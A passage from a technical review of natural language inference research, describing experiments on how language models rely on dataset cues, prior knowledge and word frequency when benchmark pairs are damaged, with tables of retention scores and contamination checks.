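In another test, McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with random ones of the same type, which does not affect whether the hypothesis follows. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3 per cent of the entailed hypotheses with the original names, 66.5 per cent with rare names and 55.3 per cent with common ones. They concluded that the models use names to retrieve memorised information. But the swap also made GPT-3.5 less likely to accept hypotheses in general. Judging by its precision, for every 100 entailed pairs in the data, it wrongly accepted about 56 non-entailed ones with the original names and about 25 with common random names. The drop in accepted entailments therefore overstates how much worse it became at telling the two labels apart.

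Finally, they separated the pairs where prior knowledge points to the right label from those where it points to the wrong one. In the table, 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model | Original names, knowledge helps | Original names, knowledge misleads | Names replaced, knowledge helps | Names replaced, knowledge misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
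| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Prior knowledge can bias a robustness score, just as a cue in the wording can. A test of well-known facts that follow from their premises makes a model look better than it is, and a test that reverses those pairs makes it look worse. Replacing names with labels such as "location X" reduced the gap for all three models. The size of the effect also depends on the dataset. On pairs from the 2005 PASCAL challenge, PaLM scored 87.1 and 83.4 with the original names.

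With the names replaced, the models relied more on a different cue. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis if its verb phrase was more common than the premise's. This cue often gives the right answer because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and specific statements entail general ones. "Run" is more common than "sprint", and anyone who sprints also runs.

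Telling the models to ignore their prior knowledge made little difference. In *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) instead tried to exploit the bias. They had a model rewrite the premise into several versions that it was likely to classify as true, asked about each version, and combined the answers.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, reported that language models still showed attestation bias and proposed fine-tuning them on counterfactual pairs, in which the hypothesis follows from the premise but is not a known fact. Outside NLI, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with questions that ask a model to suppose a changed fact. Some models ignored the supposition, while others relied on it so heavily that they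 failed to use other facts they still needed. The experiment used artificial questions with a single changed fact, so it does not show how common these failures are in other settings.

### Measuring what survives the damage

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis set out to distinguish memorisation from shortcuts. If models stay accurate on damaged input because they remember the benchmark, they should do best on pairs whose text was in their training data. If they use shortcuts, they should do best on pairs whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone, and removing the cue words should eliminate this advantage.

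They tested four open-weight models (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and four through a hosted service (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). In each prompt, they gave the model a pair and asked for one word: entailment, neutral or contradiction. Only Grok reasoned before answering.

Because the models' scores on intact pairs differ, the researchers measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

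R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here *s_clean* is the score on intact pairs, *s_pert* is the score on damaged ones, and *c* is the score from guessing. An R of 100 means that the damage had no effect, and 0 means that the model's score fell to the level of guessing.

RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8 per cent on intact pairs, 54.5 points above the chance level of 33.3. Without nouns it scored 72.8 per cent, 39.5 points above chance. Its R was therefore 72, meaning that it kept about 72 per cent of its original margin over chance.

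R can differ greatly between datasets even when the loss in accuracy is similar. RoBERTa lost 15 points on MNLI and 16.8 on RTE, where its score fell from 70.8 to 54.0. RTE has only two labels, so guessing scores 50 per cent and RoBERTa's R there was 19. R is also less precise when the intact score is close to chance, because a small change in accuracy is then a large share of the advantage over chance.

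### When a model gives nearly every pair the same answer

Damaged input also made the language models favour one answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87 per cent of MNLI pairs, up from 52 per cent with the nouns intact. Based on its raw answers, it kept only 22 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

A model may still tell the pairs apart, but favour one label so strongly that its answers hardly change. *Centred accuracy* corrects for this by subtracting each label's average score over all pairs before choosing the highest. Suppose a model's scores are log-probabilities, where values closer to zero are more probable:

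| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all damaged pairs | −1.6 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| One particular pair | −1.2 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The model's raw answer for this pair is "neutral". But it assigns entailment a higher probability here than it usually does, so the centred answer is "entailment". The correction does not use the gold labels, so it cannot raise a score by copying them.

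With centred accuracy, DeepSeek's R rose from 22 to 49. The pairs evidently still contained useful information without their nouns, much of which the raw score did not reflect. The correction mattered more for some of the other models than for others. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to between 96 and 99 per cent of the pairs in MNLI, RTE and the first round of ANLI, whereas the two OLMo models were much less affected.

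Mistral and Grok did not return the scores needed for centring, so their R comes from raw answers and may be too low.

### The contrast between MNLI and ANLI

Every model that answered directly kept more of its advantage on MNLI than on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool a model. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| System | MNLI intact (%) | R on MNLI without nouns | ANLI intact (%) | R on ANLI without nouns |
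|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

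For systems that answered directly, R ranged from 36 to 72 on MNLI and from 14 to 29 on ANLI. Mistral had the lowest R on MNLI, and the other systems ranged from 47 to 72. Size made little difference, since the two OLMo models had nearly the same R on MNLI although one is more than four times as large.

Solved examples with the nouns removed did not help the models adapt either. OLMo 3 32B had an R of 72 on MNLI with five of these examples, the same as with five intact ones. Encoders, by contrast, did better on noun-free pairs after training on noun-free text.

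Removing other words shows more clearly where the datasets differ. The ranges below cover the four open-weight models.

| Change to the input | R on MNLI | R on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| Numbers removed | 96–98 | 65–71 |
| Adverbs removed | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 30–38 | 8–23 |
| Only nouns, verbs and adverbs kept | 49–59 | 9–28 |
| Words shuffled | 32–52 | 2–18 |
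| Hypothesis alone | 17–39 | 15–32 |

The results for adverbs, which include *not* and *never*, support the idea that MNLI's cues help the models. Removing adverbs reduced the models' performance more on MNLI than on ANLI. When the models had only nouns and verbs, restoring the adverbs raised R by 19 to 24 points on MNLI but by only 1 to 5 on ANLI. As with BERT, though, these gains could come from inference as well as from shortcuts.

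Other rows suggest that cues are not the whole explanation. Numbers matter more in ANLI, whose writers often got wrong answers from their target model by using dates and ages. ANLI's hypotheses were also not much less informative to the models than MNLI's. The six language models with centred scores had an average R of about 28 on both datasets when given the hypothesis alone. On ANLI, five of the six scored higher with only the intact hypothesis than with both sentences and the nouns removed.

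Prior knowledge could explain this last result. Many ANLI passages come from Wikipedia, so a model may know whether a hypothesis about a named person or place is true, but it can hardly use that knowledge once the name is removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not test this explanation.

### Did the models remember the benchmark?

MNLI is old and widely copied, so memorisation could explain its high retention. The researchers looked for signs of memorisation in three ways.

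First, they hid a word in each pair and asked Qwen to restore it exactly. Qwen could often copy the word from the other sentence, which helped explain its suspiciously high success rate of 43 to 70 per cent on the sentence-pair tasks. When they hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the pair, the rate fell to between 23 and 35 per cent, and it was no higher for MNLI than for ANLI.

Next, they examined the probability each model assigned to the rarest words in the text, since a model tends to assign rare words a higher probability in text it has seen. By this measure, the first two rounds of ANLI were the most familiar to OLMo 3 32B. Qwen did not show this pattern.

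The third check explains OLMo's result. Its developers publish its pre-training data, so the researchers could search it for exact 13-word sequences. They found 72 and 71 per cent of the premises from ANLI's first and second rounds, compared with 21 per cent of MNLI's. Long hypotheses from either dataset seldom appeared. OLMo had therefore seen more of the source text for ANLI, the dataset on which it was less robust.

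Within each dataset, the researchers then compared pairs whose premises they had found with pairs whose premises they had not, making 80 comparisons across the four open-weight models. Seven showed a statistically significant difference, but not all in the same direction, and chance alone would produce about four. On average, the models did no better on familiar text.

This is good evidence that familiarity with a premise does not make a model robust. It is weaker evidence about memorised answers, because a passage on Wikipedia does not come with the benchmark's hypothesis and label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that their search would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies of a benchmark. They searched OLMo 2's training data instead of OLMo 3's, because the index for OLMo 3 was not yet available. For the other models, they had no training data to search.

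The 7B version of OLMo, without instruction tuning or solved examples, scored one point higher on MNLI than a RoBERTa fine-tuned on that dataset. It is an open question whether OLMo's training data included MNLI's training pairs or something similar. If so, OLMo would have learned the dataset's cues without seeing the test answers.

### Pairs that the hypothesis gives away

To test the shortcut explanation, the researchers used a simple hypothesis-only classifier to split MNLI's test pairs into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI. The easy pairs were the 54.3 per cent that the classifier labelled correctly. The researchers then compared how much accuracy the language models lost on each group.

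With nouns removed, three models lost fewer points on the easy pairs than on the hard ones, as predicted. The difference was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen. With the premise removed, the two OLMo models lost 17 to 18 points less on the easy pairs. But when only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words such as *not* and *no*, all three models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy pairs.

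The hosted models did not follow this pattern on MNLI. When nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs, the opposite of the prediction. DeepSeek showed a reliable advantage on easy pairs only without the premise, and Mistral and Grok showed none. Muse Glimmer, though an open-weight model, showed the advantage only when verbs were removed or words were shuffled.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give several possible reasons. The hosted models may use cues that the classifier could not detect, such as word overlap, or they may have memorised some of MNLI. The tests also had less power for these models, which received at most 2,000 MNLI pairs each. So the MNLI results support the shortcut explanation for the models that were most robust on that dataset, but not for all eight.

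### New pairs that no model had seen

A model can't have memorised pairs written after it was trained, so the researchers took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. They had two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, write hypotheses in two styles. One followed MNLI's instructions, with examples from its training data. The other ruled out well-known cues such as negation in contradictions.

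Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. The researchers kept only pairs on which every label matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem. This left 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without the cues. Another 52 pairs took their sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article, for a total of 368.

| Model | No nouns, MNLI style (R) | No nouns, cue-free (R) | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style (R) | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free (R) |
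|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 50 | 42 | – | – |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, the seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. Memorisation can't explain either result. The reversal also rules out one set simply being easier, since an easier set should have had the advantage both times.

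By a rough calculation, a gap of up to about 16 points in R could arise by chance with so few pairs, and only three of the eight gaps in the first comparison are larger. The agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they all answered the same questions.

The labels of the new MNLI-style pairs were also easier to predict from the hypothesis alone than MNLI's. The classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses scored 65.5 per cent on these pairs, compared with 54.3 on MNLI itself and 41.9 on the cue-free pairs. This fits the finding by Proebsting and Poliak that language models use the usual tricks more consistently than people do. Results on the new pairs may therefore overestimate how much the cues help on the original MNLI.

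On this new set, the advantage of easy pairs also appeared in the hosted models. When nouns were removed, the eight models lost 11 to 28 points less on the easy MNLI-style pairs than on the hard ones, and the difference was statistically clear for seven. Hosted models can therefore benefit from these cues, although they showed no consistent benefit on MNLI.

A careful reader might show the same reversal. About 39 per cent of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word, and none of the cue-free ones do. If the premise is "The bridge is open" and the hypothesis is "The bridge is not open", a reader can still recognise the conflict when *bridge* is missing, but not when *not* is missing. If the hypothesis is "The bridge is a ruin", the missing noun matters much more. The experiment shows that the deciding information is in different words in the two sets. Researchers would need people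 to label the damaged pairs to find out whether models use that information differently from people.

The models also scored between 93 and 98 per cent on intact pairs without the cues, so they can evidently draw these inferences when the known cues are absent. High retention on MNLI therefore means that an MNLI score cannot show whether a model draws the inference or uses a cue, not that the models are incapable of inference.

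The absolute scores would probably be lower on harder text, because the selection removed pairs that people found ambiguous. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also caution that most pairs received only one volunteer's label, that no volunteer was a native English speaker, and that the two styles differ in other ways, such as the longer hypotheses in the cue-free set. They used one prompt wording per task and only English data.

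### Robustness from knowledge in BioASQ

A model can also be robust to damaged input even when the hypothesis contains no useful cues. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence. The researchers damaged the passages for 1,519 yes-or-no questions and left the questions intact. A classifier given only the questions scored 64.5 per cent on recent test sets, below the 64.9 per cent achieved by always giving the more common answer.

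They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a random question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no. Raw accuracy would be distorted because most models answered "yes" more often when given less evidence. With no passage, the models kept 64 to 89 per cent of their advantage over chance. On MNLI, they kept 26 to 51 per cent with no premise.

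Reducing the passages to nouns and verbs did little harm either. The models kept 83 to 96 per cent, compared with 38 to 47 per cent on MNLI. Much of this came from the intact question, so the researchers also calculated how much of the *passage's* contribution survived. For four models, 51 to 73 per cent did, compared with between −8 and 25 per cent for the premises in MNLI. The figure for GPT-4o was 23 per cent, but the model needed the passages so little that this estimate was too uncertain to separate BioASQ from MNLI.

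The most likely explanation is that the models had learned the biomedical facts in training. Without evidence, they did about as well on factoid questions written after their training data ended as on older ones, so they were probably not just repeating memorised BioASQ answers. This knowledge helps because the questions are about real findings. In the 2023 experiments by McKenna and colleagues, the same kind of knowledge made models fail when a familiar statement did not follow from the premise.

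### The one model that reasons first

Grok 4.7 is the only model in the study that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it had the smallest gap between MNLI and ANLI. With nouns removed, its R was 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI. It also scored higher on intact ANLI pairs than on intact MNLI pairs.

Reasoning may have made Grok less dependent on MNLI's cues, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested it on only 400 pairs per task, so its MNLI retention is uncertain by roughly a dozen points either way. They also had to use its raw answers, so the fairest comparison is with Mistral, which they scored in the same way. Mistral's R was 36 on MNLI and 23 on ANLI, a smaller gap than for most of the others. On the new pairs, Grok behaved like the other models. It kept more on the MNLI-style pairs than on the cue-free ones and lost 22.7 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones. Researchers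 need to test more reasoning models to establish whether reasoning removes the contrast.

### Language models fine-tuned on NLI

Fine-tuning rewards a language model for using a benchmark's cues, just as it does an encoder. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 92.0 and 92.8 per cent on MNLI after fine-tuning on a small part of it. On HANS, both accepted more than 99 per cent of entailed hypotheses but rejected only 39.2 and 45.1 per cent of non-entailed ones.

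These two language models are far larger than BERT and follow the overlap rule less strictly. Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinary BERT rejected only about 5 per cent of the non-entailed hypotheses. But their RoBERTa, which is much smaller than the language models, rejected about 50 per cent, more than either of them. The comparison is rough because they trained RoBERTa on much more of MNLI.

A small training set contains very few counterexamples to the overlap rule. Zhang and Pavlick counted only 241 non-entailments with complete overlap in the whole of MNLI, and an earlier count using a different method found 727. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would therefore contain about 6 to 19. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 10,000 MNLI pairs along with data for other tasks, and the models scored 69.4 and 65.5 per cent on HANS overall.

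Both studies also tried to weaken the shortcut. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite training examples until the cues it had detected appeared about equally often with each label. This raised the HANS scores to 72.3 and 67.0 per cent. Gao and colleagues stated a sound rule and a misleading one in words, and trained the model to give the right answer after the first but not after the second. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose to 47.5 per cent for LLaMA and 50.3 per cent for Qwen. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell by at most 1.2 points, so the gain did not come only from answering "non-entailment" more often. Both models still accepted about half of the misleading hypotheses.

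Neither comparison includes the same models before fine-tuning, so neither can show that fine-tuning created the overlap shortcut. For word frequency, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*. They fine-tuned four models on entailment graphs, the source of the counterfactual pairs proposed as a remedy for attestation bias. They tested the models on Levy/Holt pairs where word frequency points to the right label and on pairs where it points to the wrong one. The table gives AUC before and after fine-tuning.

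| Model | Frequency helps, before | Frequency helps, after | Frequency misleads, before | Frequency misleads, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

The gap widened for every model, and the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had made the models rely more on frequency. Scores hardly changed on pairs where frequency misleads, so almost all of the improvement came from pairs where it helps. LLaMA-3-70B's scores changed little on either kind of pair.

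The models might instead have become better at genuine inference from specific statements to general ones. Whispering entails talking, but "whisper" is also rarer than "talk", so word frequency favours the right answer in such pairs too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need entailments in which the more general word is rarer.

The training data contain a strong frequency cue. In the entailed pairs from the entailment graphs, verbs in the hypothesis were almost six times as common as those in the premise, whereas the difference in MNLI was about 5 per cent. A model trained on the graph pairs, which were designed to stop it from answering from memory, may therefore have learned to compare word frequencies instead.
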